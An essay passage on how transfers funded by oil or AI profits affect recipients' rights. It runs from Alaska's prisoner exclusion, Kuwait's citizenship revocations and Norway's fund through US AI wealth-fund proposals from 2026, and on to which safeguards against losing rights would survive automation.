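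### Alaskans who do not get the dividend

People lose the dividend if a court sentenced them for a felony in the previous year, even if the sentence was suspended, or if they spent any part of that year in prison for one. Prisoners with earlier convictions can also lose it over a misdemeanour. A State of Alaska decision on one man's 2020 dividend quotes regulations that count time in halfway houses, in treatment centres or on electronic monitoring as imprisonment.

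The state puts an amount equal to the money this saves into a restorative justice account, rather than sharing it among other residents. Under the Alaska Statutes (2025), 10 to 13 percent of the account can go to a fund for crime victims, and most of the rest can go to the prison system.

Sidney Hertz, a prisoner who did not get Alaska's 1993 dividend, argued that the exclusion was unconstitutional. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Hertz v. Storer* (1997). Alaskans have also gone to court over the residence and citizenship rules. In *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend and Membership in the State's Political Community*, Griffin (2012) links all these disputes to the question of who counts as a member of that community.

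The exclusion disproportionately affects Alaska Natives, who make up less than a fifth of the population but were 40 percent of prisoners in 2025, according to *Wrongfully convicted Alaskans can now apply for withheld PFDs under new law* (Smith, 2026). Until September 2026, the state did not repay people whose convictions courts had overturned. They can now claim the dividends they missed, but usually have only two years to apply.

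Many of these people also lose the vote. Under another section of the Alaska Statutes (2025), a person convicted of a felony "involving moral turpitude" cannot vote until their unconditional discharge, which comes after any probation or parole. Someone on parole may therefore receive the dividend again before they can vote.

Both losses follow from a criminal conviction, so neither causes the other, and a defendant has far more protection than a pauper had before a parish board. But the exclusion shows that lawmakers can take even a payment with no means test away from unpopular people. Many prisoners cannot vote, which leaves them poorly placed to object.

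### The rentier state argument

A rentier state gets most of its money from resources or assets instead of taxes on its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to Iran in 1970, and later writers developed it into an argument about democracy. A ruler who needs taxes depends on people to earn income, report it and pay tax on it, and may have to give them a say in government in return. A ruler with oil needs much less from them and can buy support with jobs and subsidies.

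Suppose a government spends 100 million a year, with 90 million coming from taxes and 10 million from oil. If half the taxpayers refuse to pay, it loses 45 million and probably has to negotiate. If 90 million came from oil instead, the same revolt would cost it only 5 million.

Boucoyannis doubts that representation in pre-modern Europe began with this kind of bargain, but the argument could still be right about modern oil states. Its second part, that people who live on a ruler's payments have a lot to lose by opposing him, does not depend on taxes.

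### Testing the effect of oil

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule. The association also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities. Ross found at least tentative support for three explanations. Oil can let governments keep taxes low and buy political support, it can pay for stronger security forces, and it can make a country rich without the social changes that usually help democracy.

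Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, which makes it hard to isolate oil's effect on democracy. Suppose a monarchy scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a republic without oil scores 9 throughout. Comparing the two countries would make oil look very harmful to democracy, even though the monarchy did not become less democratic when it found oil.

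Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006 and controlling for each country's fixed characteristics. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make countries more authoritarian. This is a serious challenge to the rentier argument, but oil could still have affected a country whose level of authoritarianism stayed the same. An oil-rich monarchy might have become a democracy by now if it had not found oil, so the conclusion depends heavily on which countries the monarchy is compared with.

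Jørgen Juel Andersen (who had no part in *Suffering from Suffrage*) and Ross replied using the same data. They accepted that there might have been no effect before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry and began to collect the money themselves.

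The timing fits the rentier argument, because oil could free rulers from relying on taxes only once they had the income. But other things also changed around 1980. The effect also concerns authoritarian countries that failed to become democracies, so it is weaker evidence that oil money destroys existing democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places, and point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise.

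### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax. The state gives them free health care and education, helps them with housing and employs most of those who work. The emir appoints the government, but until 2024 an elected parliament could question ministers and block laws, which was unusual in the Gulf. The emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, risked almost no tax revenue when he dissolved parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

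Mass withdrawals of citizenship followed. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Regression of rights escalates amid wide, ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities* (2026) also describes the persecution of former members of parliament and online activists.

Kuwait's government revokes citizenship mainly under a 1959 nationality law. One article of the law takes citizenship from people who voluntarily acquire another nationality, and officials applied it to 120 people in February 2026 (Arab Times, *120 Kuwaitis Stripped of Citizenship Over Dual Nationality*, 2026). Another article covers forgery (The Daily Tribune, *Kuwait Cancels Citizenship of 1,266*). The interior minister has also said that people abused routes to citizenship such as distinguished service (Semafor, *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*, 2026).

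Some of those who lost their citizenship may well have obtained it by fraud. But the Gulf Centre for Human Rights finds that the campaign has disproportionately affected women who became Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. Many had given up their previous nationality to do so, and some are now stateless.

Estimates of how many people have lost Kuwaiti citizenship vary. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) gives an official figure of more than 50,000 since September 2024. *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026), from the human rights group ADHRB, cites a higher count by the Newsroom Initiative, which monitors the official gazette and had recorded 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or about 4.6 percent of citizens. That count leaves out many children and other relatives whose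 citizenship came from the person named. A Kuwaiti academic's much rougher estimate is that 250,000 to 300,000 people have been affected, or as many as one citizen in five.

A Kuwaiti decree in force since 13 April 2026 widened the grounds for withdrawing citizenship and barred courts from reviewing decisions about nationality, as the accounting firm KPMG (2026) explains. Judges had already treated most such decisions as outside their power. In 2025 the cabinet set up a committee to hear complaints, but it answers to the government and so lacks the independence of a court.

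The campaign has also reduced the political rights of some people who keep their citizenship. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate* reports that only Kuwaitis "by origin" may now vote or stand for parliament, and that the descendants of naturalised citizens will always count as naturalised. These restrictions will have a practical effect only if the emir allows elections again.

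Kuwait's government stopped its weekly announcements when the war on Iran began in February 2026, but later resumed withdrawing citizenship. In June it took citizenship from 2,192 people without publishing the specific legal grounds, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Another 415 people, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, lost theirs in October, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported more withdrawals on 6 December.

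A person who loses citizenship can also lose their civil identity card, government job, and right to state housing and free services. The government said that women who lost citizenship they had gained through marriage would keep their social benefits but not their political rights. Even if it keeps that promise, these women now receive the benefits at the government's discretion rather than as citizens, and they cannot go to court if it withdraws them.

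Citizenship gives Kuwaitis a share of the oil money, so people who lose their citizenship can lose their benefits and their political rights together. Kuwait did not punish these people for claiming benefits, whereas a Danish municipality might once have done so.

The way Kuwait pays for benefits also gives citizens a reason to want fewer fellow citizens. In Denmark, a new citizen with a job pays taxes that help support everyone else, whereas in Kuwait a new citizen is mostly one more person to share with. To use invented figures, if a state spent 10,000 dinars a year on each of 1.5 million citizens, removing 70,000 of them would free 700 million dinars a year for the rest. There is no proof that Kuwait's government acted to save money, but, like the ratepayers who never expected to need relief, the remaining citizens have a financial reason not to object.

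### Norway had democracy first

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969. By then its constitution was 155 years old, its parliamentary government dated from 1884, and women had been able to vote in national elections since 1913. It had also stopped barring people on poor relief from voting half a century earlier.

The state collects most of the profit from oil through special taxes and its own shares in the oil fields. It puts this money into a fund that parliament created in 1990 and that invests abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, governments should normally spend no more than the fund's expected real return, now set at 3 percent a year. They can spend more in a crisis.

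Trammell and Ho note that Norway's fund pays for public services rather than yearly cheques like Alaska's. The money goes through the ordinary budget, so parliament decides each year how to use it along with the rest of state spending.

Norway's strong institutions probably explain much of the contrast with Kuwait. But Norwegians also pay high taxes on their wages, and these and other ordinary taxes cover most public spending. The Norwegian government has always depended on taxpayers, so Norway is hardly a rentier state. Its experience cannot show what would happen if an established democracy no longer needed to tax its people's work.

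Venezuela, a less comforting example, became a democracy in 1958, and Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably financed its democracy for decades. Elected governments later dismantled that democracy while still controlling the oil money. Economic problems and deep inequality may have mattered more than oil, but establishing democracy before oil revenue peaked was not enough to preserve it.

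### Where AI differs from oil

An oil field cannot move abroad, so the government that controls the land can tax whoever pumps the oil. AI profits, however, may arise in another country even when the AI has replaced local workers. Such a country could lose much of its wage income without gaining any profits to tax, unless it owned shares in the foreign companies. Its government might then have nothing to pay out, and its people would depend on the generosity of foreign states or companies in which they had no vote.

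The Gulf's record also looks less alarming because its monarchies began to receive oil money before they had mass suffrage. Kuwaiti women, for example, could not vote for parliament until 2005. The rulers did not have to take the vote away from a majority of adults who were used to having it. In many of the countries that might pay people out of AI profits, nearly every adult citizen can already vote, and a government that tried to change this would meet much more resistance.

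People in oil states can still put pressure on a government by refusing to work. In Iran, the country Mahdavy wrote about, strikes by oil workers helped bring down the shah in 1978–79. If AI systems did most of the work, including running the data centres that produced the profits, far fewer people could cut off the money by striking.

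## Whether AI-funded transfers could bring the conditions back

The United States has not settled how to share AI profits, whereas Alaska, Kuwait and Norway settled long ago how to share their oil money. Politicians and think tanks were still proposing an "AI wealth fund" when Cameron (2026) reviewed the idea in *Silicon Valley Socialism* in October 2026. The details of their proposals matter because whoever writes the rules for a payment decides who gets it, what recipients must do for it and who can take it away.

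### The proposals in late 2026

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. According to the bill's official summary, companies with AI sales of at least $200 million a year would hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. A public fund would hold the shares and pay 5 percent of their value to the Treasury each year, for direct payments to people and for things like health care and housing. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress, and they would use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought harmful.

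The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the first payments could exceed $1,000 for everyone in America. A 5 percent payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people, so payments of that size would leave nothing for health care or housing. The fund could not sell its shares, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive that amount. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not yet profitable.

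Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

President Trump likes the general idea of a public stake in AI. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that in June his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a state fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a 5 percent stake for the government and wants other AI companies to do the same, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join in. The Financial Express reports that OpenAI was hoping for a valuation of up to $1 trillion. At that price, 5 percent of the company would be worth a one-time sum of about $150 per American.

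A state fund would probably need an act of Congress. Trump called for one in an executive order in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says an executive order cannot create it (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Federal agencies have instead made about 30 deals, worth $27 billion, for stakes in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel (Fortune, 2026).

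Trump Accounts are already law. According to Fortune (2026), the government contributes $1,000 to an account for each eligible baby born between 2025 and 2028, and the money must go into low-fee index funds that mainly hold American shares. The contributions come from ordinary federal money, not AI profits. If the shares grow by 7 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

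The AI companies' own plans are broader but commit them to little. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a public wealth fund for all citizens and safety nets that expand automatically when disruption passes a set level. The company calls these ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) ties its policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it would extend children's accounts towards all working-age adults and let AI companies' shares help fund them. At about 10 percent, it would add "basic needs relief", a monthly payment for people who have used up their unemployment insurance and for new workers who can document a long, unsuccessful job search. Recipients who took jobs in short-staffed fields such as elder care would get more. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the options would include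 universal basic income and AI wealth funds, though Anthropic does not yet endorse either. According to Sanders's summary, the company has proposed such funds. They did appear on an earlier list of policy ideas, which Anthropic said were not necessarily its own positions.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | AI companies, in shares | "Everyone in America" | None in the summary | Senate bill |
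| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Left open | Every citizen | None stated | Company proposal |
| Altman's 5 percent stake | AI companies that agree | Undecided, perhaps through Trump Accounts | Undecided | Early talks |
| Trump Accounts | Federal government, plus donors | Children; $1,000 for those born 2025–28 | An adult must open the account | Law |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Government, perhaps with AI shares | Eventually all working-age adults | Withdrawals for retraining, moving and similar costs | Company proposal |
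| Anthropic's basic needs relief | Government | Long-term unemployed people and new workers without jobs | Documented search for new workers | Company proposal |

Hardly anyone could live on $1,000 a year, and most people could afford to refuse it if the conditions were bad enough. Conditions would be much harder to refuse if the payments grew while wages shrank. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that long-term income support for a large part of the workforce may become necessary, and suggests funding it with taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

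### Control of the capital

Trammell and Ho rank such designs by how much control people get over the assets that produce the money. Philanthropy gives them none, because the owners choose whether to pay. Under a universal basic income, citizens can at least vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that operate in the country. A state fund adds a shareholder's powers and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, people own shares themselves, so they get the votes and dividends directly rather than through the state.

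The order is rough, because a state fund that used its votes aggressively might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders would, and a capital scheme could hand out shares without votes. Trammell and Ho also sketch an extreme version in which people own actual machines and can shut them down, as workers shut down a factory by striking. They offer it mainly to illustrate what full control would mean, and warn that it could be very dangerous if done badly.

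A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. One objection is that many people would save too little. Another is that a large fund may be able to invest and vote shares more cheaply than millions of individuals. The most relevant objection here is that people have little reason to consider how selling their shares affects everyone else. If one household in a hundred sells its shares to buy a car, the others are about as secure as before, but if 95 sell, the remaining five can end up controlling the economy that all hundred depend on.

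### Bargaining power without work

The main argument for worrying is that people have had rights partly because the powerful needed their cooperation. Employers needed workers, who could strike. Governments needed taxes on wages and, in wartime, soldiers. Rulers needed police and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI could do these jobs and generate the revenue, most people would be left with their votes and legal rights, which matter only as long as the people who control the AI respect them.

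The best-known names for this worry are the titles of two works from 2025. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human work and cooperation. As AI gradually replaces both, institutions could come to serve people less, even if nobody plans it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that, as with oil, leaders who earn their money from AI have less reason to invest in their people.

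The closest evidence comes from oil states, but studies disagree about whether oil money strengthens authoritarian rule. The history of poor relief gives the argument some support, since Denmark first relaxed its penalties for soldiers' families and Britain ended its voting ban after millions of men had served in the First World War. But paupers had little bargaining power of their own when they regained the vote. Labour parties, sympathetic officials and politicians with other aims did much to win it back for them.

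Trammell and Ho suspect the argument is too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the old. Public pensions alone cost rich countries about 8 percent of GDP on average. In Trammell and Ho's account, a rich person pays taxes because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes cheating, and the others keep paying for the same reason. This arrangement does not require the recipients to work, so it could in principle last indefinitely.

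This is good evidence that people can receive a lot of money without working. It is weaker evidence that they would keep their rights, since Sweden supported old people in institutions throughout the decades in which it denied them the vote. Pensioners are also an unusually safe group today, because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Disabled people are a harder test, because most voters do not expect to become disabled. Rich countries support them, though usually with more checks than pensioners face.

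None of this evidence comes from a country where most working-age adults had nothing to sell that anyone needed. Both sides are extrapolating.

### What most voters would gain

In the simple model of the ratepayer, a self-interested voter favours a penalty on recipients when

**t × ΔB > p × L**

or in words, when the voter's share of the savings is worth more than the expected loss from suffering the penalty. Most voters under a restricted franchise paid for poor relief and never expected to claim it. A universal payment from AI profits would reverse both of those facts.

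Suppose that taxes on AI companies fund payments of $12,000 a year to each of 250 million adults, at a cost of $3 trillion. Suppose a politician wants recipients to give up the vote, and enough people would refuse the money on those terms to save $300 billion. A nurse who bears a billionth of the tax through her pension fund's shares would save $300. But she lives partly on the payment, so her *p* is 1. If losing her vote would be as bad for her as losing $1,000 a year, she opposes the idea. A man who bears a millionth of the tax would save $300,000 and could easily do without his $12,000, but very few voters are like him.

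A majority living on such a payment would seem to have no financial reason to penalise everyone who receives it. This is an inference from a simple model, and no electorate has yet faced the choice.

The protection fails if voters can penalise a group they will never belong to. Even voters who pay no tax may profit from doing so, because when a fund pays out a fixed sum, removing some recipients leaves more for the rest. If Sanders's fund shared $350 billion a year among 340 million people and then dropped 20 million of them, everyone else would gain about $64 a year. If it paid out $7 trillion a year, the same exclusion would give each remaining person nearly $1,300 more. Larger payments therefore increase both the temptation to exclude people and the harm to those excluded.

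### Non-citizens

Foreign residents usually cannot vote in national elections, and citizens who exclude them from a payment run no risk of being excluded for the same reason. The American proposals differ on whether to include foreign residents. OpenAI would give a stake to "every citizen". Sanders promises money to "everyone in America", which would presumably include foreigners with permanent residence, but Roll Call describes his dividends as going to taxpayers.

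The US Supreme Court case *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) illustrates how weak a foreigner's claim to benefits can be. Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913 and paid Social Security tax for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it then stopped his pension. The court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four, holding that paying into the system had not given him a property right that prevented Congress from changing his benefits. People who received a share of AI profits would not even have contributions like Nestor's to point to.

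Immigration law creates another risk, because American officials can refuse permanent residence to someone they consider likely to become a "public charge", an idea inherited from the poor laws. If most people without capital lived on public payments, nearly every new immigrant would be a likely public charge under a strict reading. Unless the government wrote an exemption for payments that everyone receives, an immigrant might turn the money down to protect her application, much as the Swedish worker in Copenhagen would have been better off refusing his small sum of public support.

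### A separate tier for unpopular people

A country might give most people shares or a basic income and still keep a stricter programme for those who need more. Suppose 1 percent of adults depend on that programme, and a harsh new rule would save $1 billion a year, or $5 for each of 200 million taxpayers. If a taxpayer who votes has a one in 5,000 chance of needing the programme in a given year, and the rule would then leave them worse off by the equivalent of $10,000, their expected loss is $2 and they come out $3 ahead. Nobody is likely to campaign over $3, but voters in this position who already dislike the recipients have no self-interested reason to oppose the rule.

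Anthropic's basic needs relief would be a fairly mild separate tier of this sort, with rules of conduct but no loss of political rights. The company would also broaden eligibility if unemployment kept rising, and move benefits for the unemployed towards a common floor instead of tying them to past wages. It warns that some of its early measures could entrench a link between income and work that may later need loosening. Asking people to document a job search is reasonable while there are jobs to find, but once there are none, it starts to resemble the stone-breaking once required of people on poor relief.

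Timing probably matters too. When one worker in ten is unemployed, many voters know someone on relief or fear needing it themselves, which raises *p* and makes harsh rules unpopular. The tier would be more exposed to such rules some years later, if most people had found a new place in the economy and a minority had not. Alaska's exclusion of prisoners shows that voters can tolerate exclusions even from a payment that almost all of them receive.

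### Companies and donors that pay people directly

Private donors can set the terms of a transfer without a vote. Fortune (2025) reports that donors to Trump Accounts have already chosen different groups of children. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children aged ten or under who live in postal areas with median incomes below $150,000. The investor Ray Dalio chose about 300,000 children in Connecticut. The investment company BlackRock promised $1,000 for each child of its employees.

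These gifts are generous, and a few hundred dollars gives nobody much power over a child. But a family living just outside a chosen area has no one to appeal to, and a BlackRock employee's child qualifies because of a parent's job.

If an AI company paid ten million people $1,000 a month and stopped paying anyone who campaigned to raise its taxes, the US constitution would not normally prevent it. The federal ban on paying people to vote or not to vote does not cover campaigning, and other protections would vary by state. The recipients would be in much the same position as the men of seventeenth-century Springfield who owed John Pynchon rent. This case is hypothetical, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public schemes rather than payments on terms they set themselves. Amodei warns that companies have sometimes captured states, citing the East India Company.

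A less obvious bargain could involve the whole public. If every household owned AI shares, a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would also shrink every household's account, so voters might go easier on the companies. DeHaven makes a similar point about the government, which would own part of the companies it taxes, investigates and buys from. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a possible government stake in OpenAI came up while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, though this does not prove that one was offered in exchange for the other.

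Sanders expects public ownership to have the opposite effect, because his commissioners could use their votes to stop harmful projects. Much would depend on how badly people needed the dividends. People who got $1,000 a year from AI companies could risk losing it by opposing them, but this would be harder for people who got $20,000 a year and had no other income.

### Governments that voters cannot remove

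Universal coverage protects recipients from a hostile majority, but it could expose them to a government that no longer fears elections. English relief officials had power over the income of a small minority at any one time, while a government that paid everyone would have that power over the whole population.

Such a government could deter protest by stopping only a few payments. If 1,000 people lost their income the day after a protest, millions of others would learn that they could lose theirs for protesting. The government would also save money on each person it punished. Kuwait has already taken away political rights and benefits together.

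Elected governments can also cut people off from money quickly. In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protesters blocking central Ottawa, without court orders. The freeze was short, but almost two years passed before a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unreasonably. A person living entirely on a public payment could not wait that long for a ruling.

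Payments from AI profits would not by themselves free a government from elections. That would take something else, such as control of the army, the courts or the vote count. Amodei worries that AI could also help a government gain such control, because automated weapons might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. There is no good way to estimate how likely this is. But if a government did free itself from elections, people who depended on it for everything would be far easier to control than people who earned their own living.

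### Which safeguards would survive

Reformers broke the old link between receiving relief and losing rights by using protections that themselves depended on other supports. We can only infer whether each protection would still work in an economy that needed little human labour.

| Safeguard | What it depended on | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from unions and labour parties | Work that employers could not do without | Strikes would lose most of their force, but people could still organise and vote |
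| Governments' need for goodwill in wartime | Mass armies | Less so if machines replaced soldiers |
| Insurance that people had paid for | Wages from which to pay | It would fade as wages did |
| Votes for people who might need relief | Real elections | Yes, for as long as elections did |
| Universal coverage | Nearly everyone belonging to the same scheme | It would grow stronger, unless the scheme split into tiers |
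| Hearings and constitutional rights | Independent courts that officials obey | Yes, but mainly against governments, and slowly |
| Treaties | Pressure from other countries | Yes, though they would still be hard to enforce |
| Costly enforcement | Officials having limited time | Mostly not |

The high cost of enforcement protected recipients, though nobody designed it to. In the 1870s, some English paupers kept their vote because the overseers had no up-to-date list of them. Suppose a government wanted to stop payments to anyone who had attended a banned protest. If an official needed four hours at $50 an hour to check each person, checking 30 million recipients would cost $6 billion. If an AI system could check each person for 5 cents, the total would be $1.5 million. Amodei expects AI to be able to infer the most private details of people's lives from widely available information, and he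 wants to stop the government from buying such data in bulk.

AI could also help recipients defend themselves. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. With such an adviser, many more of the Australians caught up in Robodebt would probably have challenged the income averaging early on. But it would not help a woman whose payment stopped under a valid but cruel law, except by telling her sooner that she had no case.

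### Who could stop a payment

The designs in Trammell and Ho's ordering would also differ in who could stop a payment. Most of the designs have no written rules, so this comparison relies partly on how similar payments work in the United States today.

| Design | Who could stop the money | On what ground | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor | Almost any | Usually none, unless a contract promises the money |
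| Universal basic income | Congress for everyone, an agency for one person | A change in the law, or not meeting its rules | A hearing or court for one person; only elections against a general cut |
| State fund | Congress, an agency, or companies that pay no dividend | Other spending needs, not meeting the rules, poor profits | As for a basic income |
| Shares in a state-run account | The account's manager on government orders, or company boards | A freeze, limits on withdrawals, poor profits | Courts, with a claim to property |
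| Shares that people hold themselves | Company boards, courts or tax authorities | Poor profits, debts, unpaid tax, crime | Courts, with compensation if the state takes the shares for public use |

The main legal difference is between a benefit and property. Congress can abolish a benefit by changing the law, even for people who have paid into it, as Nestor's case confirmed. But if the government takes someone's shares for public use, the Constitution requires it to pay for them. It can still tax the income from the shares heavily, but a tax has to follow general rules, so it is hard to use against one troublesome person.

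Owning shares does not guarantee an income. A company's board can decide to pay no dividend, and a small shareholder can do little about it. People can also sell their shares in a bad year or lose them to creditors. A government could forbid sales, but then an official would have to enforce the ban and decide on exceptions, such as for a person who needs surgery. The weaver in Denmark who could keep his loom but not sell it had much the same problem.

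Accounts are also harder for a government to freeze when many firms hold them. All Trump Accounts start with an agent chosen by the Treasury, and families will later be able to move them to a brokerage of their choice, according to The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). While one agent holds them all, a single order could freeze millions of accounts. If dozens of brokerages held them, a government would have to issue many orders, and any of the firms might challenge one in court. Several independent funds, each paying part of a person's income, would offer similar protection.

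Even the most secure shares belong only to the people who have already received them. A child born in 2029 will not get $1,000 from the federal government unless Congress extends the programme. If a future Congress gave every living adult enough shares to live on, their children would still need an inheritance or another law to get shares of their own.
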